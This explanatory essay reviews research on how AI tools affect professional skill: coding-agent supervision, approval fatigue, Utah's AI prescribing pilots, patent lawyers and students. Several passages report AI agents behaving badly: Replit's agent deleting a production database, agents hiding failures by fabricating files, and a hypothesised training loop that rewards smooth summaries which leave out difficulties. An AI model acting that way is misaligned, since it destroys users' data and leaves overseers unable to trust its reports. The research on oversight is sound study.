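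Judgement may have become scarcer relative to code. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a study of more than 100,000 developers, estimates that three generations of AI coding tools together raised the number of code changes by 180% but the number of projects by only 50%. This may be because people still have to decide what is worth building and whether it is good enough to release. *More Than Productivity?* (Tang, Zhao and Karahanna, 2026) concludes that agents move developers away from implementation and towards the decisions that come before it.

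How people use AI matters too. *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes a study in which more than 200 consultants did the same strategy task. Those who kept control of the analysis and used their own judgement to evaluate the AI's suggestions were not misled by its confident mistakes, according to Fortune (2026). Others worked closely with the AI throughout and asked it to check its answers, but its justifications sometimes persuaded them to accept wrong ones. The consultants chose their own way of working, so the more careful group may have had better judgement to begin with.

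These studies show that people can do higher-level work with AI, but not that they can keep doing it well after years without the lower-level work. Cursor's experienced developers probably learned much of what they know by writing code themselves. Rousse and Scapini, who describe a new "orchestration expertise" in working with AI, acknowledge that practitioners must often supervise work they could not do themselves. In interviews for *Resume-ing Control* (2026), some recruiters said they were learning from AI, while some junior ones were afraid of doing parts of their job without it.

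The disagreement is about whether people can learn and maintain the ability to check work without doing it. A restaurant critic can judge a dish without being able to cook it, but the engineer and the dosimetrist have a task more like working out why the sauce separated and whether the rest of the batch will too.

### How to tell reorganisation from loss

The two views make different predictions about what people can do with a new case or a flawed draft. Both predict that people will spend less time producing work and more time checking it, so surveys of how people spend their time can't show which view is right. Slower manual work can't show this either, since someone can lose speed at a task they seldom need to do by hand and still judge the result well.

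| Test | If judgement has moved to a higher level | If judgement is eroding |
|---|---|---|
| Give people a new case without a draft and ask what matters and what the options are | They frame it as well as before and suggest at least as many good options | They miss important features or suggest fewer good options |
| Plant faults in some drafts | They catch at least as many as before, without rejecting more sound drafts | They miss more faults, or catch them only by rejecting more of everything |
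| Ask for their view before and after they see the AI's draft | They change their minds mainly when the draft is better | They move towards the draft whether or not it is better |

Each of these needs a baseline or a control group, as a removal test does. The results could also differ between parts of judgement. A dosimetrist might frame cases better than before because she has more time to read the patient's history, but be worse at noticing a bad plan. Averaging the two results would hide the decline, which could harm a patient.

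Researchers could also test whether people need experience of doing the work to check it well. They could give the same flawed drafts to people who used to do the work by hand and to people who have only checked it, choosing groups with similar training and years in the job. If both groups catch the same faults, employers can worry less about the loss of manual practice. If the people who have only checked miss more, the harm may not show until today's experienced staff retire, as Bainbridge suggested for automated plants.

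Ehsan and colleagues ran none of these tests, though the physicist's coffee bet came close to being one. If the team had saved its predictions all year, along with an expert's rating of each, it would have had a weekly record of how well its members could picture a plan before the AI showed them one.

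## What happens to people who supervise agents

A dosimetrist checking an AI-drafted treatment plan has a finished document to review, and treatment doesn't begin until she approves it. But an engineer supervising a coding agent has to judge work that is still under way. In an hour, the agent might read forty files, revise its plan twice, install a package and delete a folder, sometimes pausing to ask her permission. To answer well, she needs *situation awareness*, which means knowing what the agent is doing, why, and what it will do next.

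Supervisors can't rely only on reading the finished code, because some of an agent's actions leave no trace in it. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Delegation to Action Approval* that a command can delete data, and that merely reading a file can expose secrets such as passwords.

The permission request may also give the engineer too little information, in which case she could approve it as easily when alert as when tired. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but allows whatever code the script contains. Of the 290 reports of file damage that the paper examines, 105 involved a failure of the user's review. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the request hadn't shown what the command would do to their files (a few involved both).

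Wang and colleagues found in their study of incidents that what a supervisor can do about a mistake also depends on how much the agent does before it next involves them. A journalist could close the window when Microsoft's Bing chatbot kept declaring its love for him, but when Replit's coding agent deleted a company's production database, the founder learned of it only afterwards.

### How supervising agents might make people worse at it

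Mitchell and colleagues argue that using agents weakens a person's ability to supervise them. In their account, an engineer worn down by approval requests stops reading them closely, which is known as *approval fatigue*, and loses track of what the agent is doing. Her knowledge of the field also fades from lack of practice, so eventually she may miss a bad action even when she is paying attention.

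The evidence for this sequence comes from very different places.

| Step | Evidence from people who use agents | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated approvals cause fatigue | One large experiment, plus surveys and usage records | Studies of security warnings and of people supervising drones |
| Inattention lowers situation awareness | Developers' own accounts | Research on older automation, mainly from the 1990s |
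| Less hands-on work weakens skill | No direct measurements over months | Mixed results from pilots and doctors |
| Weaker skill makes supervision worse | Accounts from developers working in unfamiliar areas | Bainbridge's argument about plant operators |

The direct evidence on people who supervise agents is strongest for fatigue, which may pass after a night's sleep. A lost skill can take months of practice to rebuild. To argue that people lose skills, Mitchell and colleagues rely on evidence from colonoscopy, radiation planning and other work in which people did not supervise agents. Evidence that people click through permission requests does not show that a year of doing so makes them worse engineers.

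### Approving without reading

Anthropic designed its coding agent, Claude Code, to ask users before running commands or changing files. The company acknowledged in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that people stop paying close attention to these requests, and it later tested how much they miss.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked in a coding environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the real one in one permission request. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

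Anthropic published these figures to support replacing most permission requests with an automatic check, so it had a reason to show that people do badly. The testers also had no projects of their own at risk, so an engineer protecting her own customers' data would probably refuse more often.

Fatigue could explain the decline during a session, but so could differences between testers, because each saw only one dangerous command. Those who had already got through 50 requests when they saw it may have been the fastest clickers from the start.

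In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. This isn't alarming by itself, because that rate is correct if 97% of the requests are harmless. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they evidently do object to some things, though a plan also gives them more to disagree with than a single command does.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. The participants explicitly approved most of the actions that overstepped the agent's role. A record that a human approved an action is therefore weak evidence that anyone judged it safe.

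Many developers who say they carefully review their agents' code still often approve agents' actions without close review. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers, who had used coding agents for a median of 12 months. About half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 61% often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. This difference could easily be due to chance.

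The 61% includes developers who often approved just one of the seven kinds of action without close review, so it makes the problem seem worse than it is. For any single kind, the share was between 21% and 36%. Developers were most careful about letting agents read passwords and other sensitive files, and least careful about internet access and connected tools.

Knowing the risks didn't seem to make developers review agents' actions more closely. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Differences in how long and how often they had used agents explained little of this gap. Developers who gave their agents more independence also tended to look less closely at the requests the agents still made for approval.

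The survey also suggests why developers' attention might run out. Most (83%) said agents had reduced their workload, but 63% found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding. Half reported both. They may have less work overall but need more concentration for what remains. These are impressions from a single survey, so they can't show whether anyone's supervision got worse over the year.

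### Reviewing code they did not write

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in summer 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). Most had at least seven years of programming experience. The developers set limits for the agent in advance, planned the work with it and reviewed the result. They rarely watched it work, and most never deliberately read its reasoning.

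The developers used shortcuts when reviewing code. They assumed the agent had followed its plan, treated passing tests as proof that the code was right, and skimmed for anything odd. They also tended to trust the agent in areas they knew little about. One developer had released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. This developer had reviewed every line and said the code "looked legit", but reading every line is a much weaker check when the reader can't tell good Go from bad.

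Another developer spent quite a while working out how to change something as small as a font size, because the agent had written the code. The developer had lost situation awareness but not necessarily skill, since an equally good programmer would also struggle at first with code someone else wrote.

Some of the shortcuts may be sensible. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that the developers skipped live monitoring because they gave agents small tasks that were quick to finish and easy to check afterwards. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for Microsoft, as did the researchers. Each developer was interviewed only once, so the study can't show how their habits developed.

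*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) used code review records to follow 400 people over seven months of 2025. Each had reviewed at least ten changes that AI agents proposed to public software projects, for a total of 11,429 reviews. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Between the first and last tenths of their reviews, it rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

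In the same projects, approval of changes written by people fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so the reviewers had not become more lenient about everything. The agents' changes had not become smaller either.

Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than well-earned trust, because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back most on comments. But well-earned trust would produce the same pattern, since a reviewer who finds nothing wrong approves the change and has little to comment on. The companies behind the four main agents all updated them during 2025, so the code may have contained fewer faults. Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality, and they accept that rising approval would be rational if quality had improved.

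### The case that experienced users supervise better

A person can supervise an agent well without approving each step. Usage logs reported in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) support this view. New users let Claude Code work without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had completed about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for new users.

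Anthropic's interpretation is that experienced users stop making dozens of small decisions about harmless commands and save their attention for when something goes wrong. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. A better agent could explain both changes.

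Interruptions may rise partly because people who have turned off approval requests can only stop a bad step by interrupting, rather than refusing it when the agent asks. Not every interruption catches a mistake. About 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have differed at the outset from those who gave up after ten.

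The logs count how often people stepped in, but not how often they should have, which researchers could learn only by planting harmful actions.

Both interpretations could be true of the same engineer. She may get quicker at noticing that the agent has misunderstood her, but also become more likely to miss one destructive command among hundreds of harmless ones. The reasons developers gave Wu and colleagues for intervening fit this possibility. 65% stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Risky commands may be rarer, but missing a single one can do the most damage.

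### Hasty approvals as training data

Mitchell and colleagues describe how tired supervisors could make future agents harder to supervise. Companies commonly train AI models on people's reactions to the models' output, and often judge agents by whether users approve of the result. If tired users approve whatever is easiest to read, training on those approvals could favour short, confident summaries that leave out the difficulties. Users would then have less to examine and might approve even faster.

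This could happen without anyone intending it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent can describe a risky plan frankly or smoothly. Alert users look past the wording and approve 60% of plans either way, while tired users approve 70% of the frankly described plans and 95% of the smoothly described ones. Training the agent on alert users' approvals would favor neither style, but training it on tired users' approvals would reward smooth descriptions.

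Mitchell and colleagues call this feedback loop "potential" and support it with evidence about its parts, such as Sharma and colleagues' finding that people tend to rate disempowering conversations favourably. They also cite research in which agents hid failures, for example by fabricating files. None of this evidence shows that hasty approvals have made an agent easier to approve.

Companies have also begun to replace some human feedback with feedback from AI models. Mitchell and colleagues see this as another reason to doubt that human feedback will keep agents in check. But this replacement also weakens the loop, because fewer hasty human approvals would reach the training data.

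A smaller version of the loop could arise without retraining the model. Some proposed permission systems use a person's past decisions to learn when they can stop requesting approval. Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a settled preference. If such a system treated a tired engineer's approvals as her preferences, it would request approval less often for the actions she had stopped checking.

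### Will adaptation, better tools or alignment solve the problem?

Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise. They also argue that agents are changing too fast for people to adapt. The second argument is stronger, since an engineer who has learned where last year's model went wrong may look for errors in the wrong places this year. But they also rely on people's own reports and on a study of brain activity during essay writing, which is weak evidence about supervising agents. Anthropic's logs show that users do adapt, but it is still unknown whether they become better supervisors.

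Others say that better tools, such as clearer explanations and fuller records of what the agent did, will be enough. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but reply that people need skill to judge an explanation, that explanations can be wrong, and that no display prevents fatigue. The argument for better tools deserves more credit on attention. People reject plans far more often than single commands, and in Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who compared the old and new code line by line were less likely to approve four of the seven kinds of action without close review. More careful people may choose to make such comparisons, but having something concrete to inspect plausibly helps people pay attention. Mitchell and colleagues' reply is stronger on skill, because even an excellent display gives the engineer no practice at doing the work.

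The third objection is that alignment, meaning training AI systems to act as people intend, will make supervision unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that this relies on future advances, while safety frameworks rely on human supervision now. They add that training on people's preferences depends on the judgement of the same tired people. Their answer is convincing for today's agents, but they go too far in suggesting that supervision will stay necessary because perfect agents are unrealistic. An agent could make some mistakes and still be reliable enough that checking it is no longer worth the effort.

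### Planned reductions in Utah

Supervision can also shrink by design. In autumn 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to adults without an office visit. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), in the first stage, which is limited to 100 patients, a doctor approves every prescription. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions without prior approval and a doctor reviews them daily. After that, doctors review only a weekly sample.

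This differs from an engineer gradually paying less attention, because the state and the company agreed the steps in advance and limited what the AI can do. The AI chooses from pre-approved treatments that patients apply to the skin and doesn't handle severe acne. Fewer reviews could also spare doctors some of the fatigue of approving one routine prescription after another. But a review after the fact can't stop a bad prescription from reaching the patient.

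The early stages can rule out frequent errors but not rare ones. If doctors find no serious errors in 100 prescriptions, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. If they find none in 600, the limit falls to about 0.5%. Both figures assume that the doctors notice every serious error.

Nolla says clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations. High agreement could mean that the AI is good, that the reviewers defer to it, or both. The figure would be more convincing if the doctors had chosen a treatment before seeing the AI's choice. One of the doctors overseeing the pilot is also Nolla's chief medical adviser. Mitchell and colleagues recommend against choosing supervisors who benefit when the AI's output is approved.

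A similar plan in Utah has moved more slowly. Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions for 192 drugs there. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes a plan for doctors to review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. In early results covering five months, doctors agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. When those results came out, a practitioner still had to authorise every request.

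If Nolla's pilot reaches its last stage, the reviewing doctors may rarely see an error. Suppose one prescription in 200 contains a serious mistake and a doctor reviews 20 a week. She would see a mistake about once every ten weeks, and would have to recognise it among roughly 200 other prescriptions.

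## What happens to people who learn a profession with AI

The doctors who review AI prescriptions in Utah learned to prescribe by doing it themselves. Someone who enters a profession now may have an AI agent from the first day. If the agent does most of the work they would have practised on, they have no earlier skill to fall back on. As in the simple model of lost practice, the skills such a novice fails to develop may be noticeable only in comparison with other novices.

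### How a junior becomes a senior

A newly qualified patent lawyer spends much of her time drafting *claims*, the sentences in a patent application that define what the patent protects. She writes claims from an inventor's notes, and a senior colleague sends them back with many corrections. Perhaps she wrote that a part "must" be made of steel, which could let a competitor copy the invention in aluminium. She redrafts the claims, and next time she notices the problem herself. As her drafts need fewer corrections, the firm gives her harder inventions and less supervision, and eventually she corrects other people's drafts.

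An agent could take over much of this work by writing the first draft from the inventor's notes, removing words like "must" before anyone sees them, and revising the claims when the senior colleague comments. The junior would still receive corrections, but she could pass them straight to the agent. Her responsibility could then grow faster than her skill, because she would still have to check the accuracy of what she files. US patent lawyers must do this even when AI wrote the filing, as Nordqvist (2026) notes in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*.

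Cline (2026), in *Who Learns to Think Like a Lawyer?*, argues that AI disrupts three of the ways lawyers become experts: drafting, research and calibration. *The AI Expertise Paradox*, in Issues in Science and Technology, raises the same concern about senior scientists, doctors and judges, whose understanding it attributes to years of "productive struggle". Neither presents new data, and both leave out the benefit of fast, frequent feedback from AI. A busy senior colleague may take a week to return a draft with four comments, while an AI system can criticise the same draft in seconds, as often as the junior likes.

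### When seniors no longer need trainees

Trainees can also lose practice because their seniors get a new tool. Yao points to Beane's 2019 study of surgical trainees as a precedent. In robotic surgery, the surgeon controls instruments inside the patient from a console. When hospitals introduced it, the expert controlled the procedure and needed less help from trainees. The approved ways of learning surgery stopped working, and some trainees developed their own.

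The surgical robot took practice away from trainees because it let the expert surgeon manage with less help, not because it operated by itself. Similarly, a senior lawyer who gets a decent first draft from an agent no longer has to wait for a junior to write one. The comparison has limits, because a surgical robot still needs a surgeon, so hospitals had an obvious reason to keep training surgeons.

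Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, built an economic model of how automation affects the transfer of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that is hard to write down and that juniors pick up by working with seniors. In the model, a competitive market automates more early-career work than is good for society. This is plausible because an employer pays for a junior's slow work now, but the junior may later take the skill to a competitor.

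Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) argues that companies are already hiring fewer juniors because AI does the routine work, and that today's productivity gains depend mainly on experts who formed their judgement before AI. Bainbridge made a similar point about the first automated plants. Hiring too few juniors could leave a profession short of seniors even if AI were an excellent teacher. Whether the juniors who are hired learn less is a separate question that researchers can test.

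### Patent lawyers after three months

Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026) tested the question in their title, *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, with practising lawyers at 11 US firms that draft patents for Google. Park (2026) describes the design in detail in a Korean-language summary, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과*. The researchers randomly assigned 90 lawyers to receive an AI writing tool called InFlow for three months and 43 to work without it. InFlow rewrote passages the lawyer selected, inserted new text, commented on drafts and looked for inconsistencies. As an assistant, it left the lawyer with more to do than an agent that drafts the whole application would.

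The lawyers drafted part of a patent application for a fictional invention after about ten days and again after about ninety. The AI group could use InFlow for these drafts. At ninety days, everyone also had to work without AI to correct a draft full of planted mistakes. Six lawyers from another firm graded the results, two to each piece, without knowing who had used AI. They scored qualities such as technical accuracy and whether the patent would hold up in court.

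The table gives the AI group's average advantage in standard deviations. The table's overall figure for the unaided task comes from a newsletter, The Signal's *Human Advancement* (2026).

| Task | AI allowed for the AI group? | Completed by control and AI groups | Advantage of the AI group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft an application, day 10 | Yes | 35 and 70 | 0.34 |
| Draft a harder one, day 90 | Yes | 31 and 67 | 0.38 |
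| Correct a faulty draft, day 90 | No | 29 and 62 | 0.32 |

An advantage of 0.34 standard deviations would move a typical lawyer up by about ten places in a hundred. Juniors (defined in the study as lawyers with less than seven years' experience) improved more than seniors on the drafting tasks. But on the unaided task, seniors who had used AI scored 0.45 standard deviations higher than those who had not, while juniors showed no average gain. Juniors who had used AI had more high scores and more low scores, according to Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?*. Autor and colleagues interpret this as AI speeding up learning for some juniors and replacing it for others.

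Autor told Fortune that AI is "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*). The trial is too small to establish that AI widens differences in skill. Only 24 juniors did the unaided task, and 7 of them were in the control group. If scores are about equally spread in every group, the margin of error on the juniors' result is roughly 0.9 standard deviations in either direction. AI could have helped or harmed juniors a great deal and the trial might still have shown no average difference. The same rough calculation gives a margin of about 0.5 standard deviations for the 67 seniors, slightly more than their gain, though adjusting for differences between lawyers may have narrowed it. The split among juniors is even less certain, because one or two unusual scores among seven people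 would change how spread out the control group looks.

The trial was also unlikely to detect a failure to form a skill. Three months is less than 4% of the seven years that separate a beginner from a senior. A junior who learned nothing in that time might score only slightly worse than one who had learned at the normal rate.

The seniors' gain has other possible explanations. The lawyers had four hours in total for the second drafting task and the correction task, so if AI helped some of them finish drafting sooner, they had more time for the corrections. An AI system had also written the faulty draft, so people who had spent three months working with AI text may have become better at spotting its typical mistakes without becoming better at correcting a colleague's. A similar correction task at the start would have helped to settle this. The plan registered in Autor (2025), *AI & Expertise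 research with patent lawyers*, included a correction task in both rounds and allowed for up to 350 participants.

Google paid for the study, and all six of Autor's co-authors worked there. According to the registration, the AI group was twice as large as the control group partly to meet Google's goals for recruiting users of the product. Blind grading makes it harder for Google's commercial interest to affect the scores, and the finding about juniors does little to promote the product.

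### Learning something entirely new

A failure to learn shows up sooner when people are new to a subject. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin had developers learn an unfamiliar Python library, a package of ready-made code. Yao reports that those who could use AI did worse on average on a quiz about the library. People in the AI group who asked for explanations still learned the library, while those who had the AI write or debug the code scored far lower.

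The randomised comparison is good evidence that access to AI reduced learning here, on average. The difference between the two kinds of user is weaker evidence, because the developers chose how to use the AI, as participants did in Liu and colleagues' fraction experiment.

An experiment with 573 management consultants found no gain or loss in learning from using ChatGPT. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave some of them ChatGPT, and training in how to use it, for three data science tasks outside their skills. ChatGPT could not solve the tasks alone. The consultants who had it scored higher than the control group on all three, but lower than professional data scientists. When they later answered technical questions without ChatGPT, there was no evidence that they did better than the control group.

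AI has been compared to an exoskeleton, a wearable frame that makes a person stronger only while they wear it. For a consultant who needs one statistical analysis a year, that temporary help may be enough. It becomes a problem if her manager concludes from the analysis that she can do data science and asks her to check someone else's work.

### Competitive programmers

Experiments of this kind rarely last longer than a few months, so Yao used practice records from 2018 to 2025 instead. They covered 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise on puzzles and compete for a rating.

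Codeforces doesn't record who uses AI, so Yao inferred it from a pattern of solving more problems at the first attempt, making fewer attempts per solved problem, and making fewer quick retries to fix a mistake. Pasting in an AI's solutions would produce this pattern, but so would becoming a better programmer. Practice shifted towards the pattern among people who joined later, but the shift did not clearly coincide with the launch of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot in 2021 or of ChatGPT in 2022. This is another reason to doubt that the pattern measures AI use alone.

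Most of these users never appeared on the rosters of the two elite contests that Yao linked to the data, the International Collegiate Programming Contest for university teams and the International Olympiad in Informatics. Among those not on the rosters, a signature one standard deviation stronger after ChatGPT's release was associated with a rating gain about 18 points smaller, a difference of only about 6% of their average gain in the period. The link was smaller and not statistically significant among users on the rosters. The 18-point difference might understate any loss of skill, because nobody supervises Codeforces contests and people who practised with AI could have competed with it too.

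Both elite contests ban AI and hold supervised, in-person finals. Among the university finalists who joined Codeforces in the AI era, those whose practice had shifted more towards the signature were on teams with *higher* scores, though this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.055). The link was stronger than among finalists who joined before AI (p = 0.028 for the difference).

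Yao attributes this to the qualifying rounds, which people have to pass without AI to reach the final. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 programmers practise heavily with AI. For 800 of them, the AI solves the problems, and 1% qualify. The other 200 solve the problems themselves and use AI to explain and check their work, and 20% qualify. Heavy AI use would then look harmful across the whole group, but 40 of the 48 finalists would have solved the practice problems themselves and used AI to explain and check their work.

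Selection could produce the finalists' result even if AI taught nobody anything. People who qualify despite letting AI do their practice may be unusually talented, and any talent the qualifying rounds didn't measure would raise their teams' scores in the final. Improvement alone doesn't seem to fully explain why finalists who improved a lot solved more problems at the first attempt, because it should have had the same effect on finalists from before AI, and for them the link was weaker. The study is a reason not to draw conclusions about ordinary trainees from the habits of the best ones.

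### People who learned from AI

Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025), cited by Yao, found that an AI assistant for call-centre workers raised productivity most among new and less skilled workers. When the assistant went down, workers kept some of their extra speed. These outages were an unplanned test of how they performed without it. Workers did not choose when the outages happened, so they could not have saved their easy cases for them.

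In *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, Tsipursky (2026) treats this as evidence that inexperienced employees kept what they had learned with AI, unlike the school students in Bastani and colleagues' trial. It is some of the best evidence of learning from AI at work, because it comes from real jobs and the people who gained most were beginners. But it mainly concerns speed, and a quick reply to a customer may still be a poor one. We also can't tell from the outages how long the workers would have stayed fast if the assistant had never come back.

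Law students have benefited as well. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* describes a randomised trial by Schwarcz and three colleagues with about 100 upper-level students, who drew together a set of legal materials, applied them to a client's problem, and then revised a memo. Those who used AI for the first task did it faster, and their work was 50% to 70% better. They also did better on the second task, which everyone did without AI.

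Schwarcz and his colleagues suggest that AI had given those students a stronger foundation for their analysis. This is a real benefit, because a lawyer who understands the law better before she starts writing will serve her client better. But the second task used the same materials as the first, so the students may have understood those materials better, or worked from a better summary of them, without improving at legal analysis in general. A stronger test would give them a new client with a different legal problem a month later, without AI.

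Chess has a much longer record of people training with computers. Yao, citing Gaessler and Piezunka (2023), reports that this training raised players' ratings by about 11 points a year. By the standard rating formula, a player who gains 11 points would expect to score about 51.6% against her former self, where 50% would mean no improvement. After five years at that rate, she would expect to score about 58% against the player she was at the start. Ratings at world-champion level stayed flat, perhaps because those players already had strong opponents to train against.

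A fourth example comes from cover letters for job applications. *Learning not cheating* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) found that people who practised writing with an AI tool improved more than people who practised alone, even though they spent less time, typed fewer keystrokes and reported less effort. A second experiment repeated the result and added a group who only saw a cover letter written by AI and could not edit it. This group did as well as the people who had used the tool. The improvement probably came from seeing a good letter, and a trainee could get much the same benefit from a senior colleague's old files.

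### What separates the gains from the losses

The clearest difference is in which part of the work learners still do themselves. Chess players who train with a computer still have to find every move. The developers who asked for explanations still had to write their own code, whereas those who delegated it had little left to practise. An experiment by Reyes found a similar pattern among students. When they worked without AI a week later, those who had used it to explain concepts had gained more, while those who had used it to write text had lost their earlier improvement in quality.

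People can sometimes learn more with less effort, as the cover-letter writers did. A good example can teach a lot if the learner pays attention to it and soon has to do something similar. Call-centre customers ask many of the same questions every week, so a worker who repeatedly sees a good answer will probably remember it. But the next invention a patent lawyer works on may have little in common with the last one, so she needs to learn why a claim is good, which is harder to pick up from a finished claim.

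Autor and colleagues suggest that prior experience may also matter. A senior lawyer reading an AI's draft can recognise both clever and dangerous sentences, and learn from both. In an interview for the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Schwarcz argued that lawyers' training in the adversarial process is ideal for working with AI, because they know to ask about counterarguments. A junior can also ask for counterarguments, but may not be able to tell which ones are strong.

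But experience can't be the whole explanation. Beginners gained most in the call centre, and weaker players gained most from chess computers. In the last part of the Minnesota trial, everyone used AI to revise their memos. Students with weak drafts often improved them, while students with strong drafts sometimes made theirs worse by accepting bad suggestions they knew enough to reject.

The studies probably disagree partly because they tested different things. The developers' quiz measured how well they understood a library that was new to them, while the call-centre study measured how fast people did a familiar job. Someone could easily do well on a test of speed and badly on a test of understanding. If the patent trial had measured only how quickly juniors corrected the faulty draft, it might have found a gain for them as well.

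Fast, clear feedback may also help explain why beginners did well in some settings. A chess player who misunderstands a position loses the game that afternoon. A call-centre worker who gives a bad answer may hear about it from the customer within a minute. In both cases, beginners can find out that they are wrong without being experts. This remains a guess, because none of these studies varied the feedback to test it. If it is right, juniors are most at risk in professions where mistakes take a long time to surface. It might be ten years before a court throws out a claim that a junior patent lawyer approved, and until then she depends on a senior colleague to point out the mistake.

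## What AI help does to students' learning

A student usually finds out within days or weeks whether an answer was right, whereas a lawyer may wait ten years for a court to test a patent claim. But if an AI system wrote the student's answer, the mark reflects the AI's ability, and she may not discover the gaps in her own ability until she sits an exam without AI.

### Why practice has to take some effort

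Suppose a student has a homework problem to find the equation of the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. The student has to remember that parallel lines have the same slope, rearrange the given equation to find that slope (2/3), and write the new line as y − 3 = (2/3)(x + 2), which simplifies to 2x − 3y + 13 = 0.

When a student recalls the rule about slopes, it becomes easier to recall next time. Working out which rule applies is also practice for exams, where the question won't state the rule. If she wrongly takes the slope to be 2 because that is the number in front of x, a teacher can see the misunderstanding and correct it. If a chatbot just gives her the final equation, she skips this work and doesn't learn from it.

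Psychologists use the term *desirable difficulties* for obstacles that make practice slower or more error-prone but help people remember. For example, students usually remember more of a chapter if they try to recall it than if they reread it. *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch* (Barcaui, 2025) cites a review by Agarwal and colleagues that found consistent benefits from this kind of recall across 50 experiments in real educational settings.

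Some difficulties don't help students learn. A student who has spent half an hour applying the wrong rule is probably learning very little, and a good hint would get her back to useful work. Whether AI helps students learn should therefore depend on which kinds of effort it removes.

### A trial in high-school mathematics

The best-known test of how AI help affects learning is a trial with nearly 1,000 students at a large high school in Turkey, which Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) describe in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, published in PNAS in 2025. In autumn 2023, about fifty classes across three year groups each took part in four 90-minute sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic the class had already covered, and the students worked through practice problems and then took an exam with no books, laptops or AI. Each exam problem closely resembled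 one of the practice problems.

The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice. The control group had their textbook and notes. A second group also had GPT Base, a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4 that worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. The third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with instructions meant to protect learning. Independent graders marked the work.

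| Group | Practice score (out of 100) | Exam score without AI (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes only | 28 | 32 |
| GPT Base | 42 | 27 |
| GPT Tutor | 65 | 32 |

The percentages that Bastani and colleagues report come from these scores, adjusted for differences such as earlier grades. Compared with the control group, practice scores were 48% higher with GPT Base and 127% higher with GPT Tutor. On the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower, which is about five points out of 100, or 0.2 standard deviations. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 3% to 30% lower, so the trial is good evidence of some harm but doesn't establish how much.

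The exam came straight after practice, as it did in Liu and colleagues' experiments on persistence, so the trial can't show whether the gap would have lasted.

### How the tutor worked

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of Bastani and colleagues' paper, reproduces the AI's instructions for the parallel line problem described above. GPT Base received the problem and an instruction to help the student solve it. GPT Tutor also received the correct solution, a list of common student mistakes, and teachers' advice on how to respond to each. For example, if a student gave the slope as 2, GPT Tutor was supposed to warn that the equation was not yet in the right form to read off the slope.

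GPT Tutor also had to ask students to show their work and say where they were stuck before it helped them. It then gave as little information as possible and added more if they still struggled, but it was not allowed to give the full solution. If a student proposed an answer, it said whether the answer was correct.

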